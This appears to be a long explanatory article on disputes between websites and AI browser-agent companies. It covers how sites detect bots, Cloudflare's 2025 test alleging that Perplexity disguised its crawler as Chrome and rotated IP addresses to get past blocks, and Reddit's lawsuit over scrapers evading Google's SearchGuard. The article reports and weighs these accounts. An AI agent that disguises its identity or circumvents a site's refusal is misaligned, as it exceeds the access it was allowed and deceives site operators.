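# Disputes between websites and AI browser-agent companies over undeclared automated access

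## How websites recognise and refuse automated visitors

An AI browser agent operates a web browser for a user. It reads pages, clicks, types and, if the user allows it, logs in and buys things. Several AI companies offer such agents, but some website operators do not want them on their sites. A typical dispute starts when a user asks an agent to summarise an article or order shoes from a site whose operator has made it known that agents are unwelcome, and the agent's requests look like those of an ordinary browser. Undeclared access means automated requests sent without disclosing that they come from a bot or agent, or whose it is. The best-known case is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose browser, Comet, can shop on a user's instructions. Operators claim a right to exclude bots. Agent companies reply that their software acts for a person who may visit the site, and may therefore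 do whatever that person may do. Much of the argument depends on what a site can detect about a visitor and which of its refusals are technically enforced.

### What a request reveals

When someone at home opens a product page in Chrome, the browser sends a request to the shop's server, and the server sends the page back. The shop can learn about this visitor only from that request and the ones that follow.

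Each request comes from an IP address, the number to which the server sends its reply. Every address belongs to a larger network. According to Cloudflare's *What is an autonomous system?*, an internet provider, a technology company or a university typically runs such a network, which controls a fixed set of addresses and has an official autonomous system number (ASN). (Cloudflare sells security and delivery services to websites, and according to Harrison's *Debating The Open Internet* (2025), about 20% of all sites use it.) A request from a home therefore carries an address from a broadband provider's network, while a request from a rented server carries one from a cloud company's. Few people shop from inside a data centre, so a cloud company's address is a strong hint that the visitor is automated.

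Websites can also check the user-agent string, a line of text in which the requesting software identifies itself. Google publishes the string that its agent software sends from a desktop browser. It is the Chrome on Linux string with "compatible; Google-Agent" and the address of an explanatory page inserted. Without those additions, it would be an ordinary Chrome string. Software can put any text in this line, so nothing in the request proves that it is true.

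A site can check a bot's claimed identity against the IP address its requests come from. OpenAI and Google publish lists of the addresses their bots use, and sites can also verify Google's bots with reverse DNS, which looks up the host name behind an address. These checks expose a bot that claims to be Google's crawler but sends requests from an address Google doesn't use. They don't work against a bot that claims to be Chrome, because nobody can list all the addresses from which people use Chrome.

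If the visitor has logged in to an account, the request also carries a cookie. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026), a court filing in support of Perplexity, explains that after a login Amazon generates a unique string and sends it to the browser. The browser stores the string on the user's device and returns it with each later visit, so the user need not enter the password again. Amazon can use the cookie to identify the account, but not to determine whether a person or a program is controlling the browser.

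Websites can also identify automated visitors by their behaviour. Cloudflare's *Bot detection engines* describes several parallel checks. One compares each request with a database of fingerprints of known malicious bots. Another uses a small piece of JavaScript, code that runs in the visitor's browser, to detect headless browsers, which run under software control without a visible window. A machine-learning model compares the request's headers, session and browser signals with traffic from across Cloudflare's network, and a cookie links a visitor's successive requests so that their pattern can be assessed too. Cloudflare's *Bot scores* explains that the result is a score from 1 to 99. A score of 1 means Cloudflare is quite certain that the request was automated, 2 to 29 means that automation is likely, and 30 or more points to a human.

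Such a score is an estimate, and it misses some agents and flags some human visitors. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that agentic browsers which imitate human behaviour routinely get past traditional filters. It also cites a University of Bamberg study in which detection systems that misfired on real traffic produced "soft block" rates of 7% to 15%. An operator who tightens the filter to catch more agents will presumably also turn away more customers.

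### Asking and stopping

An operator who wants fewer automated visitors has several instruments, and they differ in whether they stop anything. The oldest is robots.txt, a file in which a site states which bots may fetch which pages. Martijn Koster, a webmaster, proposed it in 1994 after crawlers had overwhelmed his site, as *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol* recounts; it became a proposed internet standard only in 2022. A short file might look like this:

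```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /account/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /
Disallow: /account/
```

GPTBot collects pages that OpenAI may use to train its models, and the site uses this file to ask it to stay away entirely. OAI-SearchBot gathers pages for ChatGPT's search results and may read everything outside the account pages. The group marked with an asterisk applies to any other bot. The rule about account pages has to appear twice because a crawler that finds a group under its own name follows that group and ignores the general one. If two rules in a group conflict, the crawler follows the one with the longer matching path, so "/account/" overrides "/".

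A robots.txt file does not block crawlers. *RFC 9309*, the text of the standard, describes the file's rules as ones that crawlers "are requested to honor" and adds that they "are not a form of access authorization". It warns that listing a path in the file makes that path public, and it advises operators who need real control to use a security measure such as a password. If a site's server responds that it has no robots.txt file, a crawler may fetch anything on the site.

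specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* reports that only about 13% of 668,523 websites sampled in September 2026 had rules for AI crawlers. Large sites seem more likely to refuse them. PPC Land cites an August 2024 count in which 35.7% of the world's top 1,000 sites refused GPTBot, but only 12.7% refused ChatGPT-User, the bot that fetches a page when someone asks ChatGPT a question.

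A firewall sits in front of the server, compares each request with the operator's rules and refuses those that match. A rule can name a user-agent string, but it fails as soon as the software sends a different one. In August 2025, Corral, Singhal and colleagues wrote in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* that Perplexity had switched strings in this way, which Perplexity disputed. A rule can also name an IP address or a whole network, identified by its ASN. This works well against software in a known data centre but is nearly useless against software on home computers, because blocking a broadband provider's network would also block every customer who subscribes to that provider.

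Instead of refusing or admitting a visitor outright, a website can issue a challenge, a test that the visitor's browser must pass before the server delivers the page. Fastly's *Using client challenges* distinguishes interactive challenges, such as the picture puzzles known as CAPTCHAs, from non-interactive ones, in which the browser performs a small computation in the background. According to Cloudflare's *Challenge Pages*, its system verifies most human visitors automatically and requires interaction only when the browser shows non-human attributes. Challenges stop simple scripts that cannot run a page's code. An agent that drives a full browser can run that code, so passing a non-interactive challenge is, on its own, weak evidence that a person is in control.

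A login requirement also blocks requests without valid credentials, which keeps crawlers out of order histories and paid articles. It does much less against an agent that works inside a session the user has opened, because the agent's requests carry the user's valid cookie.

Finally, a site can forbid undeclared agents in its terms of service. ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements* records that Amazon's Conditions of Use require agents to identify themselves in the user-agent string and forbid them to mimic human behaviour or bypass CAPTCHAs. Like robots.txt, such terms cannot technically block an agent. Their force depends on a court, which may enforce them as a contract or, as Amazon has argued, treat access after a refusal as a breach of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US anti-hacking law of 1986.

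### Crawlers, fetchers and two kinds of agent

Each method above works differently depending on who starts a request and which machine sends it. A crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, collects pages in bulk on its operator's own initiative. GPTBot visits from addresses that OpenAI publishes and identifies itself as OpenAI's, and OpenAI has committed to following robots.txt. A website operator can therefore disallow GPTBot in robots.txt and add a firewall rule in case it doesn't comply.

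A user-triggered fetcher retrieves a page from the company's servers because a user has just asked a question. ChatGPT-User does this for ChatGPT. It identifies itself by name and uses published IP addresses, but OpenAI no longer promises that it will obey robots.txt. The company's documentation states that because a user initiates these actions, "robots.txt rules may not apply". PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* found that an earlier version had applied the rules to ChatGPT-User, and dates the change to 9 December 2025. Google likewise says that its user-triggered fetchers "generally ignore robots.txt rules". Search Engine Journal's *Google-Agent* explains the reasoning that a fetcher acting on a person's request should be treated like Chrome, which fetches the page at any address a person types, regardless of robots.txt.

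The Robots Exclusion Protocol (RFC 9309) does not settle whether a program that fetches a page at a user's request counts as a crawler. It defines crawlers as "automated clients", which covers such a program, but the example it gives is search engines, which follow links systematically, and the program does nothing like that.

Browser agents do more than fetch pages. Some run a browser on the company's servers, so their requests to websites come from there. Google says the name Google-Agent is used by agents on its infrastructure that navigate the web and perform actions at a user's request, such as its experimental product Project Mariner. Google classes Google-Agent as a user-triggered fetcher, although it can do much more than fetch. A site can recognise it by its user-agent string and confirm its identity by checking the request's IP address against Google's list. If Google left the name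 out, the requests would still come from a data centre.

With a local agent, requests leave from the user's own device. The desktop version of Comet, the example at the centre of the Amazon case, works this way according to McSherry and colleagues, who support Perplexity and rely on the court record. In their account, a conventional browser runs on the user's computer with an assistant inside it, while Perplexity's AI models run on the company's servers. When the user asks for something, the browser requests the page from Amazon and displays it, and the assistant reads the displayed page. If the task requires it, the assistant sends the user's instructions and some information about the page to Perplexity's servers, which work out the next step, and the assistant then carries out that step in the browser. Only the browser contacts Amazon, and the user's password stays on the device. Amazon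 complains that Comet takes information from Amazon's pages and passes some of it to Perplexity, which is compatible with this account.

Amazon receives the request with a household's IP address, a broadband provider's ASN and a valid cookie from a real customer. If the user-agent string is also that of an ordinary browser, only the visitor's behaviour can indicate that it is automated.

| Kind of visitor | Example | Who starts the request | Whose machine sends it | Whose login it uses |
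|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawler | GPTBot | The company | The company's | None |
| User-triggered fetcher | ChatGPT-User | The user, by asking a question | The company's | Usually none |
| Server-run agent | Google-Agent | The user, by setting a task | The company's | The user's, if the user allows it |
| Local agent | Comet on a desktop computer | The user, by setting a task | The user's | The user's, if the user allows it |

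### How much of the traffic is automated

Bots of all kinds now appear to make more web requests than people do. Osmonbekov reports that bots overtook people in Cloudflare's data in June 2026, making 57.5% of requests for web pages. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) puts bots at 53% of web traffic, up from 51% in 2024. The figures differ partly because no single company sees the whole web, as Rudy Yang, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, told Osmonbekov. Both figures come from companies that sell protection against bots.

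Very little of this traffic comes from browser agents. The majority that Cloudflare attributes to bots includes the crawlers of ordinary search engines, although SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) credited it to AI agents. AI bots of all sorts averaged 4.2% of requests for web pages in 2025, according to VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data*. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* reports the security firm HUMAN's finding that agents performing browser-style tasks made up 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in 2025, against 68% for crawlers gathering training data. HUMAN also measured growth of 7,851% in agent traffic over a year, from a very small base. The 1.7% is probably too low, because detection systems count agents that name themselves or match a known signature, and they record undeclared agents that pass for people as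 human visitors.

### What each side stands to lose

Publishers worry mainly about money. Harrison writes that the commercial web grew up on a bargain in which search engines copied pages and in return sent visitors. Publishers could show those visitors advertisements or sell them subscriptions. An agent that reads a page and reports back to its user takes the content without sending a visitor. One publisher quoted by Harrison complains that agents "won't see nor click any ads" and will not sign up to newsletters. Automated visits also distort the figures sites use to judge their pages. Seer Interactive, a marketing firm cited by Osmonbekov, warns that agentic browsers can inflate measured engagement.

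Server load, the complaint that led to robots.txt, matters more with crawlers than with agents, since a crawler may request the entire site and a shopper's agent requests a few pages. Account security matters more with agents, because they may act inside an account that holds a delivery address and a saved card, while a crawler has no account. Criminals also use bots to break into accounts (Imperva attributes 46% of account-takeover incidents to financial services), and a site has a harder time telling a customer's agent from a thief's script if both pose as Chrome.

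Retailers also want to protect their influence over shoppers, though they mention this less readily. A shop that deals with its customers directly decides what they see first and what it recommends. If an agent browses for them, much of that influence passes to the agent's maker. Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* describes the dispute as a fight over who gets to be the intermediary in online buying. It notes that Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, which leads critics to suspect that Amazon's rules for outside agents shield it from competition.

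Exclusion threatens the agent companies' product, because an assistant that the largest shop and the main newspapers block is not very useful, and an agent that identifies itself is easy to block. Perplexity has warned of a "two-tiered internet" in which access depends on whether the companies that run web infrastructure approve of a person's chosen tools. Some users agree, including one quoted by Harrison who asks why a language model that visits a site on his behalf should fall into a different legal category from his Firefox browser. Sites that refuse agents may also lose business. Yang regards agents as a new category of customer and doubts that many business owners will want to cut themselves off from it.

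## Cloudflare's August 2025 test of Perplexity, and Perplexity's reply

Website owners were complaining about Perplexity more than a year before Cloudflare tested it. Perplexity's main product is an answer engine, which finds web pages relevant to a user's question and summarizes them. In June 2024, as Harrison recounts, the magazine Wired accused the company of plagiarism. That same month a website owner set his robots.txt to exclude Perplexity, asked it about an article on his site and got a summary anyway. His server logs indicated that Perplexity had used a headless browser and had not sent its user-agent string. When he asked the chatbot how this had happened, it replied that it should not have provided the summary. The logs are stronger evidence than that reply, because a language model can write an apology without any information about how the software around it fetched a page. In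 October 2024 Dow Jones and the New York Post sued Perplexity over what they called "content kleptocracy".

On 4 August 2025 Cloudflare made much the same complaint, this time with an experiment and figures from across its network. Perplexity rejected the accusation within about a day. Much of the disagreement is about who sent several million requests a day, and neither company's post includes the records that would settle it.

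### Cloudflare's interest in bot control

Cloudflare's servers handle traffic between its customers' websites and their visitors, and absorb floods of junk requests meant to knock a site offline. Cloudflare can therefore compare traffic across millions of sites and filter it for customers who want fewer bots. The company was worth about $69 billion when it accused Perplexity.

Cloudflare sells bot control. In July 2025, a month before it accused Perplexity, it announced that customers could block AI crawlers or charge them fees, as CyberScoop notes. Charging fees depends on effective blocking, because a crawler that can get pages free by posing as someone's browser has no reason to pay. In 2026 Cloudflare also announced Precursor, which monitors mouse movements and typing rhythm throughout a visit for signs of automation. One firm that helps companies appear in AI answers, quoted by Harrison,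 accused Cloudflare of trying to become "the toll collector on the information superhighway". That firm also has an interest in the dispute, because its business needs AI systems to reach websites.

Perplexity's description of Cloudflare as a would-be gatekeeper has some basis in a count reported in Lahore Times' *One Cloudflare Switch Hides 2.5m Websites From ChatGPT and Baidu* (2026). The web research firm Piperic examined 71.5 million live websites in November 2026 and found that about 3.5 million disallowed OpenAI's GPTBot. On 71% of those, the list of disallowed AI crawlers was identical to the one Cloudflare inserts when an owner turns on a single setting. Piperic found 32 names on that list, but the example in Cloudflare's documentation has eight, so some owners may exclude more bots than they realise. However, the count concerns OpenAI's crawler, and the customers who complained about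 Perplexity had written rules against Perplexity's bots by name.

Cloudflare also keeps a list of verified bots. Operators must identify their bots accurately, do only what they say they will do and avoid abusive behaviour (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules*). Under Cloudflare's policy, an operator proves a bot's identity through its IP addresses or through Web Bot Auth, a scheme for signing requests, and loses its place on the list if it breaks the rules. A place was valuable in 2025 because Cloudflare then allowed verified bots by default (Help Net Security, 2026, *Cloudflare changes AI crawler access rules*). Perplexity was on the list, and by its own account it was also a Cloudflare customer.

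### The test

Cloudflare began investigating after customers complained that Perplexity could still get their content. They had disallowed Perplexity in robots.txt and could see their firewall rules blocking its two declared bots. PerplexityBot builds the company's search index, and Perplexity-User fetches pages when someone asks a question. Corral and colleagues at Cloudflare checked the pages in question and confirmed that the blocks were working.

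Cloudflare then bought several new domains and put content on them. No search engine had indexed the sites, and Cloudflare had not made their addresses discoverable. Each had a robots.txt file that disallowed all bots from the whole site, and Cloudflare added firewall rules to block Perplexity's declared bots. When Cloudflare asked Perplexity about the domains, it replied with detailed information about their exact content.

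According to Corral and colleagues, Perplexity first tried to read sites under its declared name. When the firewall blocked it, further requests arrived with the user-agent string of an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac. They came from IP addresses outside Perplexity's published range, and both the addresses and their networks changed in response to blocks. Sometimes the software did not fetch robots.txt.

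Cloudflare says it saw this activity on tens of thousands of domains. It says 3–6 million requests a day came from the undeclared crawler and another 20–25 million came under the declared name Perplexity-User. By those figures, between 11% and 23% of the combined requests were undeclared.

Cloudflare's bot-detection system scored all of the disguised traffic as automated, and none of it could pass the company's managed challenges. Customers who blocked or challenged all suspected bots were therefore already protected. The exposed sites were presumably those that relied on robots.txt and on rules naming Perplexity's bots. When Cloudflare blocked the disguised requests, Perplexity still produced answers, but it drew them from other sources and they lacked the details of the original pages.

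Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT for comparison. ChatGPT-User fetched robots.txt, which prohibited access, and stopped. The testers then replaced the robots.txt prohibition with a block page, and ChatGPT-User stopped again. Cloudflare saw no follow-up requests under another name in either trial. Corral and colleagues call this the appropriate response and cite OpenAI as an example of good practice.

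OpenAI has since dropped its promise that ChatGPT-User would obey robots.txt, so the robots.txt half of that comparison might end differently if it were repeated. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), a study of how AI search agents treat websites' instructions, finds that AI companies differ on this point. Anthropic says its bots respect robots.txt, with no exception for fetches that a user starts, while xAI's documentation leaves the matter open. OpenAI's change does not affect the block-page trial, which is also closer to the main charge against Perplexity, that it came back under another name after a site had refused it.

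Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. It also added the undeclared crawler's characteristics to a ready-made firewall rule that all its customers, including non-paying ones, can use against AI crawlers.

### Perplexity's reply

Tech.co's *Cloudflare Says Perplexity's AI Bots Ignore No-Crawl Directives* reports that a Perplexity spokesperson told The Verge that Cloudflare's post was a "publicity stunt" with "a lot of misunderstandings" in it. According to Harrison, the company also said that the bot Cloudflare had named "isn't even ours". Perplexity soon gave a fuller answer in *Agents or Bots?* (2025).

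Perplexity spends much of its reply arguing that its agents are not crawlers, because they "only fetch content when a real person requests something specific". It says the agents use the content immediately, and that it neither stores the content nor trains models on it. By this argument, the 20–25 million declared requests were not scraping. Perplexity adds that blocking these agents harms people who use an assistant to research a medical condition or compare product reviews.

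Perplexity likens its agents to Google's user-triggered fetchers, which also ignore robots.txt. The comparison addresses only part of Cloudflare's complaint. Sites can identify and block Google's fetchers, but Cloudflare also accused Perplexity of getting around blocks by changing its user agent and IP address.

Perplexity denied that the undeclared traffic was its own. It wrote that Cloudflare appeared to have mistaken "3-6M daily requests of unrelated traffic from BrowserBase" for Perplexity's. BrowserBase runs browsers on remote servers for its customers' software to control. Perplexity said that it used the service only occasionally, for "highly specialized tasks", and made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through it. TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* quotes the same figures from the company's post on X. If the figures are right, Perplexity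 was responsible for at most 1.5% of the traffic that Cloudflare attributed to its undeclared crawler.

Perplexity said Cloudflare had made the supposed mistake either because it wanted publicity from using a customer's name or because it had failed at basic traffic analysis. Perplexity also complained that Cloudflare had obscured its method and declined to answer questions, and said Cloudflare's diagram of the crawling bore no resemblance to how Perplexity's systems work.

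| Requests | Cloudflare's account | Perplexity's account |
|---|---|---|
| 20–25 million a day under the name Perplexity-User | A declared crawler that tried to scrape sites against their wishes | Fetches for users, not scraping |
| 3–6 million a day that looked like Chrome | Perplexity's undeclared crawler | Unrelated traffic from BrowserBase |
| Fewer than 45,000 a day through BrowserBase | No separate figure | Perplexity's own, for specialised tasks |
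| Visits to the closed test domains | Perplexity's, partly in disguise | No comment |

Harrison finds the denials inconsistent because, as he reads them, Perplexity first disowned the bot and then admitted that it was Perplexity's, supplied by BrowserBase. But in its reply, Perplexity says the millions of requests were unrelated to it and admits only to a much smaller number through BrowserBase.

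A more serious weakness is that Perplexity never mentions the test domains. It also doesn't say that it stays away from sites that have blocked it, or that its BrowserBase requests carry its name. Search Engine World's *Perplexity Says an Agent isn't a Bot*, written the day after Cloudflare's post, observed that the reply "doesn't dispute the core claim" and reframes it. That is fair about the test but too strong about the whole reply, since Perplexity does dispute having sent most of the undeclared requests.

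### What the test domains can show

The test domains are the strongest part of Cloudflare's case. A chatbot that describes an article on an established site may have used an old copy, a search engine's index or another site that quoted the text. None of these should have existed for sites Cloudflare had just set up. Some software must have read the pages after they went online and passed the text to Perplexity, although robots.txt excluded every bot.

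The effect of blocking the disguised requests is perhaps the most direct evidence Cloudflare offers. Once the block succeeded, Perplexity's answers no longer included details from the original pages. If the requests had come from an unrelated BrowserBase customer, blocking them should not have changed Perplexity's answers. However, Corral and colleagues mention this result only in passing and do not report how often they tried the block or on which sites.

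The test domains may not have stayed secret once the testers typed their names into a chatbot, but a leak to a search engine would explain Cloudflare's results poorly. While examining how OpenAI's ChatGPT agent identifies itself, the programmer Simon Willison had the agent visit an address on his own site that logged each request. Just over a minute later, Microsoft's Bingbot requested the address too. However Bing learned of it, a new address can evidently reach a search engine quickly, and the search engine could then supply the page's text to an AI company. This would explain some answers about a supposedly undiscoverable site. But Bingbot gives its own name, and the robots.txt files on the test domains told it to stay out, whereas the requests Cloudflare describes imitated Chrome.

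The test reveals less about purpose and scale. Cloudflare triggered the visits by asking Perplexity questions, so they were fetches for a user, as Perplexity maintains, and the word "crawlers" in Cloudflare's title goes beyond what the test established. Cloudflare could not observe whether Perplexity kept the pages, and it could not tell from the answers alone whether the disguised requests came from Perplexity's own machines or a supplier's. Whose machines sent them hardly matters to the site owner, because in both cases software working for Perplexity read pages whose owner had refused Perplexity access, and did so without disclosing whose software it was.

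### The millions of daily requests

The figure of 3–6 million requests a day depends on Cloudflare having correctly identified the crawler on tens of thousands of customers' sites. On a test domain, Cloudflare knew what its staff had asked Perplexity and when. It didn't have this information for customers' sites, so it had to recognise the crawler by its characteristics. Corral and colleagues write that they did this with "a combination of machine learning and network signals", without explaining further.

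A fingerprint of this sort identifies a type of software running in a certain place, and several companies may use the same type. BrowserBase's customers presumably run similar browsers on the same servers. If Perplexity's disguised requests went through BrowserBase, a fingerprint derived from them might also match the traffic of every other BrowserBase customer, and Cloudflare would then have counted that traffic as Perplexity's. The traffic scored as automated and failed Cloudflare's challenges, but this doesn't show that it was Perplexity's, because other customers' traffic would be automated too.

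Perplexity's objection is plausible, but the company did not prove it. Records of its BrowserBase use would have been the simplest support for the figure of 45,000, and BrowserBase could presumably have supplied them, but Perplexity published none.

Cloudflare's post has larger gaps. It omits the number of test domains, the number of questions, the server logs, a list of the IP addresses or networks involved, and any estimate of how often the fingerprint matches someone else's software. Cloudflare had a good reason to withhold the fingerprint, since an operator who knows it can change the software to avoid detection. That reason applies much less to the logs of a few test sites that had already served their purpose.

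The two accounts are also easier to reconcile than the companies' statements suggest. Perplexity may have used BrowserBase to reach sites that had blocked it, and Cloudflare may have overestimated how often this happened by a factor of 70 or more. Neither company published anything that rules this out, and it would explain both the test results and Perplexity's indignation about the numbers. Perplexity would still have to explain thousands of instances of undeclared access a day, rather than millions.

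### Evidence from outside the two companies

No independent party appears to have confirmed or refuted either account of the August 2025 events. Later writers often repeat Cloudflare's accusation as established, but this adds no evidence. For example, *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a system of consent and payment for automated access, states that Cloudflare "documented" the conduct, citing Cloudflare itself. The website owner's logs from 2024 are independent of Cloudflare and show something similar, and Harrison relies partly on them in concluding that Perplexity was doing what Cloudflare accused it of. But the logs cover one site, fourteen months earlier, whose owner had excluded Perplexity through robots.txt.

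*Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (May 2026) is the closest thing to an outside check. It traced which visitors to a website supply which chatbots by planting canary tokens, which are unique strings of text, in web pages. If a string later appears in a chatbot's answer, researchers can work out which visitor collected it. This links a particular request to a particular answer, which Cloudflare's network-wide fingerprint could not do.

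The study traced Perplexity's text to two visitors, PerplexityBot and Google's crawler Googlebot, and found no generic browser. But it found generic browsers supplying four other chatbots: Grok, Qwen, Reka and Solar. This gives some support to Search Engine World's *CloudFlare Says Perplexity is Crawling with Stock Agent*, which argued in 2025 that AI companies were already scraping stealthily and that the only new development was Cloudflare's decision to publicise it.

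The result reflects mildly well on Perplexity's conduct in 2026. It cannot clear the company of the original charge, because Corral and colleagues predicted that the behaviour would "almost certainly change" once they published. A later test would also have to block Perplexity's declared bots at the firewall, because Cloudflare saw the disguise appear when those bots were blocked. The Googlebot finding also suggests another explanation for some of the customers' original complaints. If a site blocks Perplexity but admits Google, its text may still appear in Perplexity's answers without any disguised visit. That explanation does not apply to the test domains, which also disallowed Googlebot.

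Server logs from late 2026 provide similar evidence. Search Engine Journal's *Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents (Nov 2026)* (2026) counted about 6,900 visits a day to its own site from PerplexityBot, fewer than one from Perplexity-User, and about 11,100 from ChatGPT-User. Perplexity may by then have answered most questions from its index without fetching pages afresh, but the logs cover only one site, and a count of named bots cannot include visits made under a false name.

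### Relations between the companies in late 2026

Cloudflare has not withdrawn the accusation. In October 2026 it cited the case as a precedent in *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026). In the passage, which Rijo quotes, Cloudflare says it removed Perplexity's bot after the bot sought material on sites that had opted out of scraping and then tried to get around their blocks. The passage is worded as definitely as the 2025 accusation and offers no new evidence.

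The October post describes a system for monitoring verified bots after approval. Cloudflare records whether each bot obeys robots.txt and whether it slows down when a server replies that it is receiving too many requests. It will use these records to assign each bot to a "trust band", which it plans to publish. Customers will later be able to set the level of trust below which they treat a bot's traffic differently. Rijo points out that Cloudflare removed Perplexity in a one-off decision, whereas the new system could detect such conduct earlier and respond gradually.

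It is unclear whether Perplexity has regained its verified status. Cloudflare's *Bot reference* lists PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User among the AI bots that Cloudflare's tools identify, but a listing does not mean that Cloudflare approves of the bot. Help Net Security reports that since a policy change in July 2026, verification has confirmed only who operates a bot, and admission depends on the bot's category and the site's settings.

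With its new categories, Cloudflare partly concedes Perplexity's point that fetching a page for a user differs from crawling. *내 사이트, 내 규칙* ("My site, my rules"), a Cloudflare post in Korean from July 2026, separates search and training from a category called "agent". This covers automated activity on a person's behalf, usually in real time, and includes both ChatGPT-User and AI systems that control a browser. Perplexity gains little from the concession, because for domains that joined Cloudflare on or after 15 September 2026, Cloudflare blocks agents by default on pages with advertisements, reasoning that the owners of those pages want people to see the ads.

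Cloudflare now has a partnership with OpenAI, which it cited as a good example in 2025. In October 2026, Cloudflare (2026) described joint work to help AI systems find useful pages and make fewer wasted requests. A pilot covering about 1% of Cloudflare's network helped OpenAI discover and index hundreds of millions of new pages, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Explains 503s, Robots.txt Limits & Bracket URLs*. The partnership gives Cloudflare a commercial tie to one of Perplexity's main competitors, but it came more than a year after the ChatGPT comparison and is no reason to doubt what Cloudflare observed then.

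## Reddit's lawsuit over content that reached Perplexity through scrapers

In October 2025 the discussion site Reddit filed a lawsuit in federal court in New York, making an accusation related to the one about disguised collection that Cloudflare had published in a blog post. Unlike Amazon's lawsuit, Reddit's does not involve anyone's login. The court can therefore rule on whether software may legally bypass a bot barrier on public pages without also deciding what a customer may let software do inside an account.

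Reddit's accusation is less direct than Cloudflare's. It mainly alleges that specialist firms disguised their software as human visitors and copied Google's search results, which include excerpts from Reddit, and that Perplexity used the material in its answers.

### What Reddit alleged

Reddit sells access to its users' conversations, and Google and OpenAI have licences. It restricts other companies' crawlers with rate limits, CAPTCHAs and a robots.txt file that excludes all unapproved bots. According to its *Complaint* (2025), Reddit wrote to Perplexity in May 2024 demanding that it stop scraping the site and stop using Reddit content without a licence, regardless of how it obtained the content. Perplexity replied that it did not train models on Reddit content and would respect robots.txt.

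Reddit says that Perplexity's citations of Reddit then rose forty-fold. It took the figure from an outside observer, who had guessed that the two companies had signed a deal. The increase shows that Perplexity relied more heavily on Reddit, but not how it obtained the text. Perplexity could have fully kept its promise about robots.txt, because Reddit's file governs visits to Reddit's own site, not Google's.

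The complaint names three data firms. SerpApi, a Texas company, sells Google's search results in a form that software can use. Oxylabs, from Lithuania, sells scraping tools and access to proxies, which relay requests to websites using their own IP addresses instead of the sender's. AWMProxy also sells proxies, and Reddit links it to a Russian-run botnet that went offline in 2021.

Google protects its results pages with SearchGuard, a system that gives visitors a challenge automated software cannot ordinarily solve. SerpApi advertised ways around such defences, including false user-agent strings, changing IP addresses and technology that would "mimic human behavior". Its founder, Julien Khaleghy, had described "creating fake browsers" with addresses that looked to Google like those of normal users. SerpApi's methods for getting past Google's defences were much the same as the disguises Cloudflare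 described.

Reddit subpoenaed Google, which counted the results pages containing Reddit material that each firm's software opened between 1 and 13 July 2025: about 1.84 billion for SerpApi, 781 million for Oxylabs and 482 million for AWMProxy. Reddit did not explain in its complaint how Google attributed the disguised requests to each firm. The totals also cover what the firms collected for all their customers, so they can't show how much went to Perplexity, if any did. For that link Reddit relied mainly on a trap and on SerpApi's website, which listed Perplexity as a customer.

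### The trap post

Reddit created a test post that, by its account, only Google's search engine could crawl and that was not otherwise accessible online. Within hours, Perplexity's answer engine was answering queries with the post's contents. Reddit concluded that Perplexity, its co-defendants or both must have scraped the post from Google's results pages.

The post, like Cloudflare's newly created sites, was too recent for its text to have come from an old copy. If Reddit had confined the post to Google, the text must have reached Perplexity through Google. The canary-token study of May 2026 supports this explanation, since it traced some of Perplexity's text to Google's crawler.

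The trap could not show who took the text from Google. It could have been SerpApi, Oxylabs, a supplier unknown to Reddit, or Perplexity itself. No one observed the collector getting past SearchGuard, either. Reddit infers this from the fact that none of the defendants had an agreement with Google for bulk access to its results.

Reddit also left out details that an outsider would need to assess the test. It reported a single post but not the questions it asked or the answers it received. Those answers could show whether Perplexity reproduced more than Google's results page, which normally displays only an excerpt. Reddit did not explain how it kept other crawlers out. If it checked only the user-agent string and not the IP address, software posing as Googlebot could have read the post directly.

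### The anti-circumvention rule

Reddit's June 2025 lawsuit against Anthropic included claims of breach of contract and trespass, which fit a company that scrapes Reddit's own site. In the Perplexity case, scrapers allegedly copied Reddit's content from Google's pages, and Reddit based its case on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US copyright law, rather than the CFAA, the anti-hacking law Amazon relies on.

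Section 1201 forbids people to break digital locks on copyrighted works. Perplexity (2026) quotes the statute's definitions in its motion to dismiss the case. A technological measure "effectively controls access" if, in its ordinary operation, a visitor must supply information, such as a password, or go through a process, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. To circumvent the measure is to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" it without the owner's authority. Circumvention is an offence whatever the person does with the work afterwards, although US appeals courts disagree about whether it must have some connection with copyright infringement. Section 1201(a)(2) also forbids trafficking in tools that defeat access controls, and section 1201(b) forbids trafficking in tools that defeat protections against copying and other infringing uses.

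A robots.txt file is not such a lock. In December 2025, another judge of the New York court ruled in a case against OpenAI that crawling a site while ignoring its robots.txt does not break the anti-circumvention rule, as Sookman explains in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*. Reddit's CAPTCHAs and rate limits are better candidates, but as Perplexity pointed out, Reddit did not allege that any defendant had encountered them. Reddit therefore had to rely on SearchGuard, which raised an awkward question of ownership because SearchGuard belongs to Google and most of the posts belong to the users who wrote them.

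### The ruling of July 2026

Perplexity first asked the court to dismiss the case in January 2026. Reddit amended its complaint in February, and Perplexity and SerpApi filed new motions to dismiss in March. In April, Reddit told the court that the defendants "do not even attempt to deny" circumvention, according to MLex's *Reddit defends amended DMCA claims against Anthropic, data scrapers* (2026), whose headline mistakenly names Anthropic. The lack of a denial is weak evidence of circumvention, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and considers only whether they plausibly amount to a violation.

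On 31 July, Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of the case proceed. *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), a summary of the decision by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, sets out his reasoning.

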